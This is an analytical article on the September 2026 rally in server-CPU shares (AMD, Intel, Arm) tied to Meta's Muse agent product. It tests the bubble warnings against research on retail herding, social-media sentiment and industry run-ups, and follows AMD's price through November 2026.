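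The shortage of server CPUs began before Muse's launch, which supports the first part of Cramer's argument. His emphasis on Muse is harder to defend, because the product's users in late September would have needed only about 5,500 processors even if none of them shared, and Intel had the weakest known connection to it.

His claim about interest rates could be right about orders and still wrong about share prices. Meta may buy the same number of processors whether rates are 4% or 5%, but higher rates reduce what investors will pay for distant profits. Vamvakidis and Wu made the same point about AI-related shares. For a company that pays out all its profit and grows at a constant rate for ever, a simple formula shows the effect:

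price ÷ profit = 1 ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A ratio of 41 means that the required return is about 2.4 percentage points above the growth rate. If investors demand half a point more, the ratio falls to 34 and the share loses 17% of its value. At a starting ratio of 19, the same change lowers its value by about 9%. No real company fits the formula exactly, but it shows why expensive shares are more sensitive to rates.

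Citi's October target of $800 for AMD rested on its forecast for the server-CPU market. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because the shares would reach it if the profit forecast rose 30%, from $15 to about $19.50 a share, and investors kept paying 41 times expected profit. If the forecast stayed at $15, investors would have to pay 53 times expected profit.

A price target raised after a rally is weak evidence that the rally was justified, because once a share passes its old target, the analyst has to raise it or effectively advise clients to sell. Citi did publish the market forecast behind its target, so investors can at least dispute its assumptions, such as rapid growth in sales of CPUs for AI agents.

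Earnings growth gives the optimists firmer support. AMD's share price had risen 185% in 2026. If analysts' profit forecasts had not changed over that time, the January price would have been only about 14 times expected profit, a third of AMD's ten-year average. Such a low ratio is very unlikely for a company investors already regarded as an AI supplier, so higher profit forecasts must account for a good part of the rise.

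The IMF partly accepted this argument. Its October report, as summarised in 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), acknowledged that the core AI companies had so far been profitable, which had eased pressure on valuations. The worry was that the profits might not last. A price ratio based on expected profit doesn't capture that risk, because at any given price it is lowest when forecasts are most optimistic. If AMD's expected profit halved while its price stayed the same, its ratio would rise from 41 to 82.

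### Josh Brown, Denise Chisholm and the comparison with Cisco

The podcast that Phillips described had covered September's arguments in June. On it, the investor Josh Brown compared chip shares with Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet. In March 2000 Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world, and its shares traded at more than 150 times its earnings. The shares lost most of their value over the next two years. The internet kept growing and Cisco survived, so an investor could be right about the technology and the company and still lose money by paying too much.

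A company with a price-to-earnings ratio of 150 needs a lot of earnings growth just to keep its share price level as the ratio falls. In June 2026 Cisco's shares cost 43 times its earnings over the past year. If a company's ratio falls from 150 to 43, its earnings have to grow 3.5-fold to hold the share price. If AMD's ratio fell from 41 to 19, its expected profit would have to grow about 2.2-fold. AMD was therefore much less exposed than Cisco had been, but still not safe.

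Phillips argued that the comparison failed because the leading chip companies traded at 11 to 26 times expected earnings. AMD was well outside that range by September. Chip profits also rise and fall in cycles, so a memory maker's ratio can look low when its profits are near a peak.

Denise Chisholm, a strategist at the fund manager Fidelity, answered Brown that "price might be understanding something you don’t quite get". Thousands of investors trade on what they know, and some work closely with suppliers and customers. Their trades can move a price before the evidence is public, so a rise that looks unreasonable to an outsider may reflect information the outsider doesn't have yet. She added that the gains in Nvidia and Micron, which had risen 986% in a year, matched the growth in their earnings.

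AMD's share price did rise before some of the evidence appeared. Tom's Hardware reported on 25 September, four days after the rally, that Muse ran on AMD processors. But investors already knew that Meta was a large AMD customer, and Intel rose even more than AMD with no similar report afterwards. Chisholm's argument applies equally to any rising share, including Cisco in March 2000. It gives critics a reason to check what they might have missed, but it can't justify a particular price without separate evidence, such as her earnings figures.

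Chisholm also put the historical odds that chip shares would beat the market over the following 12 months at 70%. If the index was further above its 200-day average than at any time in 25 years, none of the earlier cases from that period was as extreme. The 70% should also be compared with how often chip shares beat the market across all 12-month periods. If that rate were 60%, a hypothetical figure, her finding would add only ten percentage points.

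### How well the June warnings were timed

Brown's comparison appeared on 4 June, two days after the Nasdaq closed at a record that it did not beat until 21 September. Later in June, Bank of America's managers set a record for crowding, and UBS also raised crowding as a concern that month. Chip shares kept rising until July and then slumped.

Judged by AMD's share price, the same warning looked premature in the first weeks of July, correct in August and costly by late September. The shares reached $558.37 on 15 June and later peaked at about $580. An investor who sold on 15 June could have bought back at $493.41 in mid-September, 12% cheaper, or for as much as 19% less near the bottom of the summer range. An investor who sold that day and was still waiting to buy back on 21 September had missed a gain of 10%.

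Investors who heeded the warnings by selling a broad technology fund gave up very little. 24/7 Wall St. listed the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, at 30,241 during trading on 4 June and at about 30,254 at the close on 28 September.

In June, fund managers acted on their concerns by cutting their net overweight in technology from 33% to 26%, even though only 21% of them thought AI shares had reached "euphoria" and 56% called the mood a "boom". By October the overweight had risen to 37%. As a group, they had sold before the summer slump and returned in greater numbers after prices recovered, so they may have gained little from their caution.

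Four months is too short a time to settle the argument between Brown and Chisholm. Cisco's shares took two years to lose most of their value, and a decline on the same schedule would run until 2028. Chisholm's forecast covers the 12 months to June 2027. She allowed a 30% chance of being wrong, so a poor year for chip shares would not refute it.

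## What research says about extreme optimism and steep price rises

Economists studying large sets of past cases have found that sudden rushes of retail buying usually come before losses, though mainly in small companies. They have also found that an industry whose shares have risen very steeply is much more likely than usual to crash. Its average return afterwards is still about the same as the market's, because industries that don't crash often keep rising.

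### Rushes of buying on Robinhood

Robinhood, a US trading app popular with first-time investors, used to publish how many of its users held each share. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) used those counts from May 2018 to August 2020 to find days when users rushed into a share, which they called herding events. A share had a herding event if it had at least 100 holders the day before and its percentage increase in holders was in the top 0.5% of that day's increases.

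The study found 4,884 herding events, about nine a day. The shares rose by an average of 14% on the day of the event, then trailed the US market by 4.7 percentage points over the next 20 trading days, mostly within the first five. Losses were larger after sharper increases in the number of holders. When that number grew by at least 10% in a day, the average loss relative to the market over the following month was 1.8%. When it grew by at least 750%, which happened only 45 times, the loss was 19.6%.

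Barber and colleagues attribute this to attention. Retail investors can buy any stock they notice, but they mostly sell only stocks they already own, so a burst of attention produces more buying than selling. The price rises too far and falls back when the rush ends. An outage that shut Robinhood for almost all of 2 March 2020 supports the first part of this explanation. Retail traders' share of trading fell 28% below its usual level in the 50 stocks attracting the most attention, but only 6% below it across all stocks.

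Arm's 17% gain on 21 September 2026 resembles a typical herding day, but Arm was worth $342 billion, far more than the companies whose shares tended to fall after herding. Shares in companies worth less than $1 billion lost about 4% over the five days after a herding event. Among larger companies, the average effect was close to zero, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. The other two CPU companies were worth even more than Arm.

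The definition is also hard for a widely held share to meet. Before the pandemic, the number of holders rose by 47% in the median herding event. Apple had 645,535 Robinhood holders on 3 August 2020, so a rise of that size would have required about 300,000 new holders in a day. Retail traders could therefore have bought a great deal of AMD on 21 September without causing a herding event. Outsiders can't check whether one occurred, because Robinhood stopped publishing its holder counts in August 2020.

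### Attention and sentiment on social media

Investors can discuss a share a lot without being optimistic about it. Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Market Signals from Social Media*, measured attention and sentiment separately on Stocktwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha, a site for longer investment articles, from 2013 to 2021. They measured attention by the number of posts and sentiment by how bullish the posts were. After removing reactions to company news and each company's usual levels of attention and sentiment, they combined the results for the 1,500 companies most discussed on Stocktwits into daily measures of attention and sentiment for the whole market.

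The market typically rose for five days before a day of unusually high sentiment, then lost nearly all of that gain over the next 20 days. Unusually high attention followed market declines, and prices fell further the next day. Sentiment also tended to rise after one or two days of gains, which fits the earlier evidence from Stocktwits that mood follows price.

These patterns were modestly useful. A strategy that adjusted its S&P 500 holdings daily according to the two measures would have earned 4.6% a year more than a risk-free investment. Its yearly results ranged from a loss of about 1% to a gain of nearly 10%.

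When the same researchers studied individual companies, they found a different result for sentiment. Bullish posts about a company preceded slightly higher returns, while surges of attention preceded quick reversals. The link between bullish posts and higher returns disappeared after the GameStop frenzy of January 2021, when retail traders drove up the shares of a struggling video-game retailer. On this evidence, an "extremely bullish" label for AMD would have been a weaker warning than a jump in the number of messages about it.

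*GIFfluence* (2025), another study of Stocktwits, supports the result for the whole market. It measures mood from the GIFs that members post. Cheerful GIFs accompanied rising markets and preceded lower returns for up to a month, with the strongest effects in small companies and volatile ones.

Attempts to predict individual share prices have been less successful. In *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment*, Kmak, Chmurzyński and colleagues (2025) applied three methods of measuring sentiment to Reddit posts about GameStop and the cinema chain AMC, one of which used a language model trained to interpret the forum's slang and emojis. They found only a weak correlation between sentiment and prices, even though retail traders had moved both shares.

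*Unleashing Expert Opinion from Social Media for Stock Prediction* (2025) reports a test closer to how people read a Stocktwits label. The researchers collected every Stocktwits post from 2017 to 2023 and looked for days when a share had more than 30 posts and over 85% of them leaned the same way. They predicted that the price would move in that direction the next day, and used the test to argue that most posts were too noisy to guide trading. A lopsided mood may therefore be a poor reason to buy or sell a share.

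### What happened after steep rises in whole industries

The economist Eugene Fama defined a bubble as an irrational price rise that "implies a predictable strong decline" and argued that nobody had found a reliable way to predict such declines. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested his argument on US industries from 1926 to 2014.

"Bubbles for Fama" defines a run-up as an industry's shares returning at least 100% over two years and beating the market by at least 100 percentage points. If the market returned 30%, the industry had to return at least 130%. The paper also requires a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were merely recovering from a slump. It defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after the run-up first appeared.

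They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. The chance of a crash in an ordinary two-year period was only 14%. The table shows the results for thresholds above and below 100%, and for industry sectors outside the United States.

| Threshold | US run-ups | US crash rate | Average US return over the next two years, relative to the market | Run-ups elsewhere | Crash rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
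| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3 points | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1 point | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0 | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14 points | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10 points | 51 | 67% |

The crash rate rises steadily with the threshold, but average returns are unremarkable up to 100%. At that level, the 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%. The gains and losses almost exactly cancel:

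(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) ÷ 40 ≈ 0%

The market also returned about 0% over the same periods, so an investor who held every industry after its run-up would have matched the market. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise alone doesn't predict unusually low average returns. At thresholds of 125% and 150%, average returns look worse, but there are too few cases to rule out chance.

In the industries that crashed, prices kept rising for an average of six months after the run-up first qualified, gaining another 30%. Computer hardware qualified in March 1999 and rose another 113% over the next 17 months, but by March 2001 it was 32% below its March 1999 level. An investor who sold when it qualified missed that gain but still did better than one who held for the full two years.

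Greenwood and colleagues found that a steep run-up went with a much higher crash rate even among industries of similar volatility, so volatile industries' greater tendency to crash doesn't fully explain the link. They accept that their crash rates don't prove investors were irrational. Investors may have reasonably raised their valuations on good news, then lowered them when later news disappointed.

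The study also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. Before a crash, volatility had usually increased, younger companies had risen more than older ones, and more companies had issued new shares. More of the price rise had come in the second of the two years, and the whole market was more expensive relative to its past profits. With 11 characteristics tested on 40 cases, some could appear useful by luck, but six passed a statistical correction for this.

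Trading volume and sales growth, which often come up in arguments about bubbles, did not separate the groups. Trading was heavy in both, so the near-normal volume across US exchanges on 21 September is little comfort. Sales growth was also high in both, which weakens the argument that fast-growing chip companies are safe from a crash. It doesn't refute the argument, because the test used past sales and the optimists were counting on future profits.

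### The chip index compared with the thresholds

AMD's shares had risen about 187% since the start of 2026, but the thresholds apply to industries. The closest available measure is the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. It rose roughly 40% between late September 2024 and the end of 2025, and at its record in the spring of 2026 it was up another 59% for the year. If it was at that level again on 21 September, its two-year return was:

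1.40 × 1.59 − 1 ≈ 123%

That passes the 100% test for the index's own return. Assuming the US market returned 30% over the same two years, the index beat it by 93 points and narrowly missed the second test. The index rose further before its July peak and then slumped, so its September level could have been higher or lower than the spring record. The table shows how much this matters.

| Index gain in 2026 by 21 September | Two-year return | Lead over a market up 30% | Highest threshold passed | US crash rate at that threshold |
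|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110% | 80 points | 75% | 36% |
| 59% (the spring record) | 123% | 93 points | 75% | 36% |
| 70% | 138% | 108 points | 100% | 53% |
| 85% | 159% | 129 points | 125% | 76% |

An index gain of about 64% for the year would have passed the 100% threshold. The crash rate in every row is at least two and a half times the ordinary 14%, and it doubles between the second row and the last. The chip index was therefore in a range where history suggests a serious risk of a crash, though a difference of a few percentage points could change the estimate considerably.

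The two-year period in which Greenwood and colleagues look for a crash may also have begun before the rally. They date a run-up from the first month an industry qualifies and don't count another for two years. If chip shares first qualified in June or July, the summer slump and the September recovery both fall within that period.

The index differs slightly from the industry in the study. It limits the weight of its largest members, while Greenwood and colleagues would count Nvidia at its full market value. They also include only ordinary shares of US companies, which would exclude Arm. Either difference could move the result across a threshold.

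Comparing the rally with run-ups that ended in crashes gives mixed results. About 83 of the 123 points in the spring-record example came in 2026. In past run-ups, the second year added an average of 123 points when a crash followed and 91 when none did. The example leaves out any gain in the last months of 2025, so its second-year figure was probably somewhat higher, but it doesn't clearly fit either group. Younger companies were not obviously leading the rise, since AMD and Intel are both more than 50 years old.

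### From average results to three companies

Forty run-ups are a small sample. If they were independent, the 53% crash rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 38% to 67%. The 80% rate, based on 15 cases, would be compatible with 55% to 93%. The real uncertainty is greater because several industries often rose and fell in the same boom. Eight of the 21 crashes came from two periods, the late 1920s and the dot-com boom.

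Chipmakers appear only once among the 40 run-ups, as part of the electronic equipment industry. That industry qualified as a run-up in December 1999, rose another 31% in three months and then fell 75% from its peak. One crash is weak evidence of how often chip booms end that way. Computer software had three run-ups in the sample and crashed after only one of them.

The tests outside the United States add 107 run-ups in 31 countries, with a similar crash rate at the 100% threshold. They are only partly independent evidence, because many of those sectors took part in the same worldwide booms, including the dot-com boom.

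A company's crash rate also differs from its industry's. AMD's shares could fall 40% if it lost server-CPU sales to Intel, even while the industry kept growing, or rise during a mild slump if it gained enough of those sales. Individual shares vary more than industries do, so a 40% fall within two years should be more common for AMD than for the chip index, regardless of sentiment on Stocktwits.

Moving into other shares may not protect investors from an industry crash. In the 21 cases that ended in crashes, the whole US market lost an average of 13% over the two years after the run-up. Greenwood and colleagues found that strategies for avoiding crashes worked better when investors moved into safe short-term assets than into other shares. Even those strategies had almost no advantage over a one-year period, because prices so often kept rising first.

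A 40% fall from the close on 21 September, a crash by this definition, would have taken AMD's shares to about $369. That was still about 70% above their price at the start of the year, so someone who bought in January could have kept a large profit. A buyer at the 21 September close would have needed a 67% rise to break even.

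## What happened to prices, mood and orders after the rally

AMD's shares rose for about two more weeks after 21 September, then lost far more than the rally had added. They reached a record $658.52 on 6 October. AMD then reported record revenue and forecast faster growth, but in late November its shares fell to $370.40, just under 40% below their 21 September close. EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026) gives both prices and puts the shares at $418.68 on 27 November, shortly before the market closed early.

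The table compares later prices with those on Friday 18 September, before the rally, and Monday 21 September. All are closing prices unless marked otherwise.

| Date | Share | Price | Change since 18 September | Change since 21 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Arm | $304.35 | +10% | −6% |
| 30 September (midday) | AMD | $602.40 | +8% | −2% |
| 6 October (record high) | AMD | $658.52 | +18% | +7% |
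| 3 November | AMD | $483.90 | −14% | −21% |
| 5 November | AMD | $404.40 | −28% | −34% |
| 9 November | AMD | $508.58 | −9% | −17% |
| 12 November | AMD | About $585 | +5% | −5% |
| 13 November | AMD | $534.06 | −5% | −13% |
| 27 November (near the close) | AMD | $418.68 | −25% | −32% |

At the last of these prices, AMD was worth about $683 billion, based on the June share count. It had lost about $321 billion in market value since 21 September, three and a half times what it gained that day. Its shares were still up about 95% for the year.

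### Late September

Arm fell 8.48% to $304.35 on Thursday 24 September, three trading days after the rally, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Arm leads Wednesday's losers with an 8.5% drop as Bruker tops the* (2026), whose title wrongly gives the day as Wednesday. The percentage implies a close of about $333 the day before, so Arm had risen further after its 17% jump. Meta's shares rose 4.6% on the day Arm fell, so a sudden loss of confidence in Muse is an unlikely cause.

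Intel fell on 28 September, the day Cramer recommended it, but was up 3% at $119.23 by midday on the 30th (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Rises 3% as Chip Contender Caps Off Surprisingly Strong September*). If Intel had about 5 billion shares, its market value was equivalent to $115 a share before the rally and $129 after it. By that estimate, the stock had lost more than half of its one-day gain by the 30th.

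AMD held up better. Its shares were at $602.40 on 30 September, up 22% from 15 September. They gained about 30% over the whole month if they began it near $463, towards the bottom of their summer range. The shares slipped 1% on the 30th. AMD had recently agreed to buy World Labs, which develops AI for three-dimensional environments, for about $8.2 billion in stock. Some investors worried about dilution, but at the 30 September price AMD would issue only about 14 million shares, less than 1% of its total.

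### The October decline

AMD's shares peaked at a record on 6 October, the same day as the Citi report that supported an $800 price target. In Bank of America's October survey, from the same week, fund managers reported their largest overweight in technology since 2020.

Chip shares then fell over several days with no single large shock. A VanEck chip fund lost 7.22% in the six sessions to 13 October, its worst streak since May 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of Cramer's programme. Early on 15 October AMD was down 5% and Intel 5.9%, and both fell about 3% more the next morning. *Intel and AMD Drop 3% as Rotation Out of AI Chip Stocks* (Moadel, 2026) linked the second drop to investors reconsidering the cost of building AI infrastructure. By 2 November AMD had dropped to about $467, 29% below its record.

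Interest rates explain at most part of the decline. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from just under 5% on 21 September to above 5.30% in October. Under the constant-growth formula used earlier, if investors require a return 0.3 percentage points higher, a share priced at 41 times profit loses about 11% of its value. But the yield was back at 4.95% on the night of 3 November, close to its September level, and AMD had closed that day 21% below its 21 September price. Investors must also have become less confident about AMD's profits, or less willing to take the risk of owning its shares.

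### AMD's results and the fall of 5 November

AMD published its third-quarter results after trading closed on 3 November. Revenue was $13.38 billion, up 44.7% from a year earlier and above the roughly $13.1 billion analysts had expected. Earnings were $2.09 a share. *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 17.3%* (Lincoln, 2026) reported that data-centre revenue nearly doubled and that AMD expected total revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027. MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026) reported that the shares climbed in evening trading, but they closed only 1% higher the next day.

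The September share price already reflected expectations of strong growth. At the third-quarter rate of $2.09 a share, AMD would earn $8.36 a share over four quarters, while analysts in September had expected about $15 over the following 12 months. An 80% increase, in line with AMD's revenue forecast, would bring earnings to about $15. The results therefore made the September estimate more credible but gave investors little reason to raise it. Jadeja (2026), in *AMD Fell 16% in a Month Before Earnings. Forecasts Call for 501%*, put the shares at 190 times earnings just before the results, but this figure appears to use past profits, so it isn't comparable with the September ratio of 41.

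On Thursday 5 November AMD fell 17.3%, from $488.78 to $404.40. The often-quoted drop of 12.2%, to its lowest price since July, was measured at 9:53 that morning. AMD lost about $138 billion in market value that day, 1.5 times what it had gained on 21 September.

The whole market fell with AMD. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, the Nasdaq 5.5% and the Dow 3.4%. *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 12.25%, its second-largest fall on record. If AMD usually moved one and a half times as far as that index, a drop of about 18% would be normal on such a day, slightly more than AMD's actual fall. The chip selloff would then be enough to explain AMD's fall without any bad news about the company.

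AP's *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day since Trump's tariff* (2026) gave two reasons for the selling. After Democrats won nationwide victories in the midterm elections of 3 November, investors thought governments might force pauses in data-centre construction. They also worried that expensive borrowing would slow construction. The worry about borrowing fits the preceding weeks better than the day itself, because the ten-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% that morning.

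The election explanation has a timing problem too. Investors already knew about the Democratic victories on Wednesday, when AMD rose 1% and the S&P 500 had its best day in three months. Cramer said Microsoft gained 6.7% and Amazon 6.1% that day because investors thought limits on construction would force the companies to spend less. Lower spending would also mean fewer chip orders, and Nvidia fell 3.2% the same day. Investors may have needed another day to apply the same reasoning to AMD, which would partly explain the delay.

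Ehsan found no company announcement that could explain Thursday's fall, and no large cloud company had cut its spending plan. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028. If builders lost half of that, the 2028 additions would shrink by 15%, and AMD also sells in other countries. A 17% cut in the value of all AMD's future profits is hard to justify from that estimate alone, much as Muse's known audience could not justify the September gain. But investors may have feared that restrictions would last well beyond 2028.

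Forced selling by leveraged funds probably added to the fall. A triple-leveraged fund tracking a chip index that lost 12.25% would lose about 37% in the day. For every $1 billion of assets it held on Wednesday, it would have to sell about $735 million of exposure to return to triple leverage. But AMD was already down 15.9% by late morning, before most such funds trade, so their selling cannot have caused most of its drop.

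### A rebound and a second fall

AMD recovered the whole loss in two trading days, closing at $449.04 on Friday and $508.58 on Monday 9 November. 金融界's *AMD(AMD.US)飙涨13%创半年最佳，“大空头”伯里却泼冷水* (2026) reported that AMD gained 13.26% on Monday because Google Cloud had chosen its EPYC processors as the host CPUs for a new system built around TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and because the investment firm Oppenheimer had raised its rating on AMD. The investor Michael Burry attributed the rise to news about Nvidia, whose shares fell that day, and wrote that he would not make the trade.

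Monday's rise added about $97 billion to AMD's value, slightly more than the 21 September rally did. This time investors could point to an announced customer for server CPUs, although nobody gave the size of the order.

After three more gains, AMD reached about $585 on Thursday 12 November, 45% above its close a week before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) reported that AMD then lost 8.75% on Friday. Thomas Hayes of Great Hill Capital, who in September had seen investors returning to AI shares, now thought the industry would suffer in the short term because Nvidia would stop financing its customers' purchases. No cancelled deal had yet supported his prediction. The IMF had raised a similar concern about circular financing in October.

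AMD fell almost 8% again on 19 November, losing about $67 billion in market value. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling After*, pointed to a short seller's report on AMD's exposure to China, sales by investors raising money to buy newly listed Anthropic shares, and a reversal in the wider market. The short seller stood to profit if AMD's shares fell, and investors who sold AMD to buy Anthropic may not have changed their view of AMD. The shares kept falling to a November low of $370.40, then rose 3% on 27 November for no obvious company-specific reason.

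### What Reddit users thought

24/7 Wall St.'s Reddit lists of 22 and 23 September are closer to the rally than its list of 30 September, and neither labels AMD "bullish". On the morning after the rally, Meta led with 408 comments and the label "split". Of the five most discussed shares and funds, only the S&P 500 fund SPY had a clearly bullish label. AMD was second on the 23rd, also labelled "split". These lists are the nearest dated evidence of retail mood, and they don't fit widespread euphoria. Mood on Reddit may have differed from mood on Stocktwits, though, and many traders post on neither.

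| Morning reading | Label for AMD | Comments | What AMD's shares did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Split | 273 | Reached a record on 6 October |
| 7 October | Bullish | 301 | Were 29% below the record by 2 November |
| 4 November | Split | 603 | Rose 1% that day and fell 17.3% the next |
| 5 November | Bullish | 186 | Fell 17.3% that day, then rose 45% in five sessions |

24/7 Wall St. recorded a bullish reading on 7 October, one day after AMD's highest price and at about the worst time to buy. A trader who sold on bullish readings would have done well that month. Doing the same on 5 November would have avoided that day's loss, but a trader who stayed out would have missed a rebound that more than made up for it. The "split" readings were no better a guide, since one came before a record and the other before a crash. The bullish reading of 5 November probably still reflected AMD's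 good results, because 24/7 Wall St. took it minutes after trading opened.

The number of comments may have been more useful than the label. AMD drew 603 comments on 4 November, twice as many as on 7 October, and its shares fell sharply on 5 November. Cookson and colleagues found that surges of attention on Stocktwits often came before quick reversals in individual shares. But users had an ordinary reason to discuss AMD on the morning after its results, and nearly every large chipmaker's shares fell too.

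One trader's exit on 16 October looks better timed than any of the labels. 24/7 Wall St.'s *A trader banked $16 million on AMD and SOXL, then walked away* (2026) reported that the trader had owned AMD since June 2025, also traded a leveraged chip fund, and had now sold everything. The trader thought economic pressures had cracked the market and planned to stay out of shares for a while. The post appeared about two and a half weeks before AMD closed near $467. But other traders must have sold just as confidently in April or June, missed much of the climb and attracted far less attention.

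### Orders for Muse and for everything else

No company had announced a processor order for Muse by the end of November. Meta said on 21 October that Muse had more than 10 million accounts, but it did not disclose how many CPUs Muse used or how many Meta planned to buy. The evidence of growing demand for AMD's products came from sources other than Muse.

AMD's data-centre revenue combines server CPUs with GPUs, so its near-doubling does not show how quickly CPU sales grew. The multi-gigawatt commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that Jadeja mentions do not isolate CPU demand either, because gigawatts measure the power that all of a data centre's equipment draws, and GPUs draw most of the power in an AI system.

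Google Cloud's decision is clearer evidence of CPU demand, but it concerns host CPUs. The case for Muse depended mainly on the servers that run agents' tools. Host CPUs would still sell if consumers lost interest in personal agents, as long as companies kept building AI systems.

Moadel reported in late September that Intel's executives had described strong CPU demand from AI agents, that Intel had signed multi-year server agreements, and that supply still trailed demand for some products. These statements support the broader argument that agents need CPUs, but they don't show how much of the demand comes from consumer products such as Muse rather than from coding agents and other agents that businesses run.

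In late September, buyers of server CPUs reportedly faced waits of 25 to 30 weeks. Such waits suggest a shortage, though they can grow when factories produce less as well as when customers order more. With a wait that long, chips ordered on 21 September would arrive between mid-March and mid-April 2027. AMD's third quarter ended less than three weeks after Muse's launch, so its revenue for the quarter could hardly have included a new order for the product. However, large customers often reserve supply in advance, and Meta may have received chips sooner under an existing agreement.

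Whatever Meta ordered, AMD's forecast for 2027 did not depend much on Muse's autumn audience. Assuming, for illustration, that AMD's 2026 revenue was about $50 billion, growth of 80% would add $40 billion. If users did not share processors, those needed for Muse's 2.5 million daily users in October would cost about $264 million, less than 1% of that increase. Processors for 100 million users would cost $10.5 billion on the same basis, about a quarter of the increase. AMD could therefore meet its forecast without much growth from Muse, and Muse's success would not rule out a large shortfall.

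### Judging the warnings and forecasts

The warnings about AMD's share price look justified at late-November prices. An investor who sold at the close on 21 September missed a further gain of at most 7% and could later have bought back for as much as 40% less. AMD's price on 27 November was also 25% below its 15 June level, so even the June warnings, which had looked costly to follow in September, look justified. But on 12 November, the September seller could have bought back for only 5% less, and an investor who sold on 15 June would have had to pay more than the sale price.

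The critics' warnings about crowded trades fit early November best. The fall was very large for a day without company news, investors traded a record $80 billion of the main Nasdaq-100 fund, and AMD's price recovered within two sessions. A crowded trade might behave this way when many holders try to sell at once. The IMF's earlier warning about AI shares and rising bond yields fits October reasonably well. In September, investors had heard plenty about high valuations but much less about elections and building permits.

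Implicator's objection about Muse's processor use remained unanswered in late November, and share prices could not settle it.

Cramer, one of the optimists, had argued that higher interest rates could not stop the cycle of CPU demand. AMD's results and 2027 forecast were consistent with this, since revenue was growing and no large cloud company had cut its plans. But its share price had fallen. If analysts still expected AMD to earn $15 a share, investors were paying 28 times expected profit on 27 November, down from 41 in September.

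Analysts who set price targets did not anticipate the fall either. JPMorgan raised its target for AMD from $550 to $575 on 4 November, the day before the crash, while keeping a neutral rating. The brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald repeated its $700 target the same day. From its price on 27 November, AMD would have had to rise 91% to reach Citi's target of $800. Analysts usually set targets for about a year ahead, so these forecasts could still come true. Forecasts of the server-CPU market in 2030 will take much longer to test, and two months of share prices are almost no evidence for or against them.

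The later fall doesn't prove that $615.52 was the wrong price in September. Suppose investors had then seen a 70% chance that AMD would be worth $700 by late November and a 30% chance that it would be worth $418. The average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is:

0.70 × $700 + 0.30 × $418 ≈ $615

A price of about $615 would have been fair on those odds, even though the shares would have fallen to $418 three times in ten. One bad outcome is therefore not enough to judge whether the odds were sensible, just as the record on 6 October was not enough to show that the buyers had been right. The probabilities are invented, so they are not evidence that investors reasoned this way.

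A fairer test would use what investors could have known on 21 September. They knew that an election was coming and that AMD's valuation depended on years of rapid growth. Anyone who bought AMD mainly because of Muse was already guessing at the size of Meta's orders when the shares were at their record.
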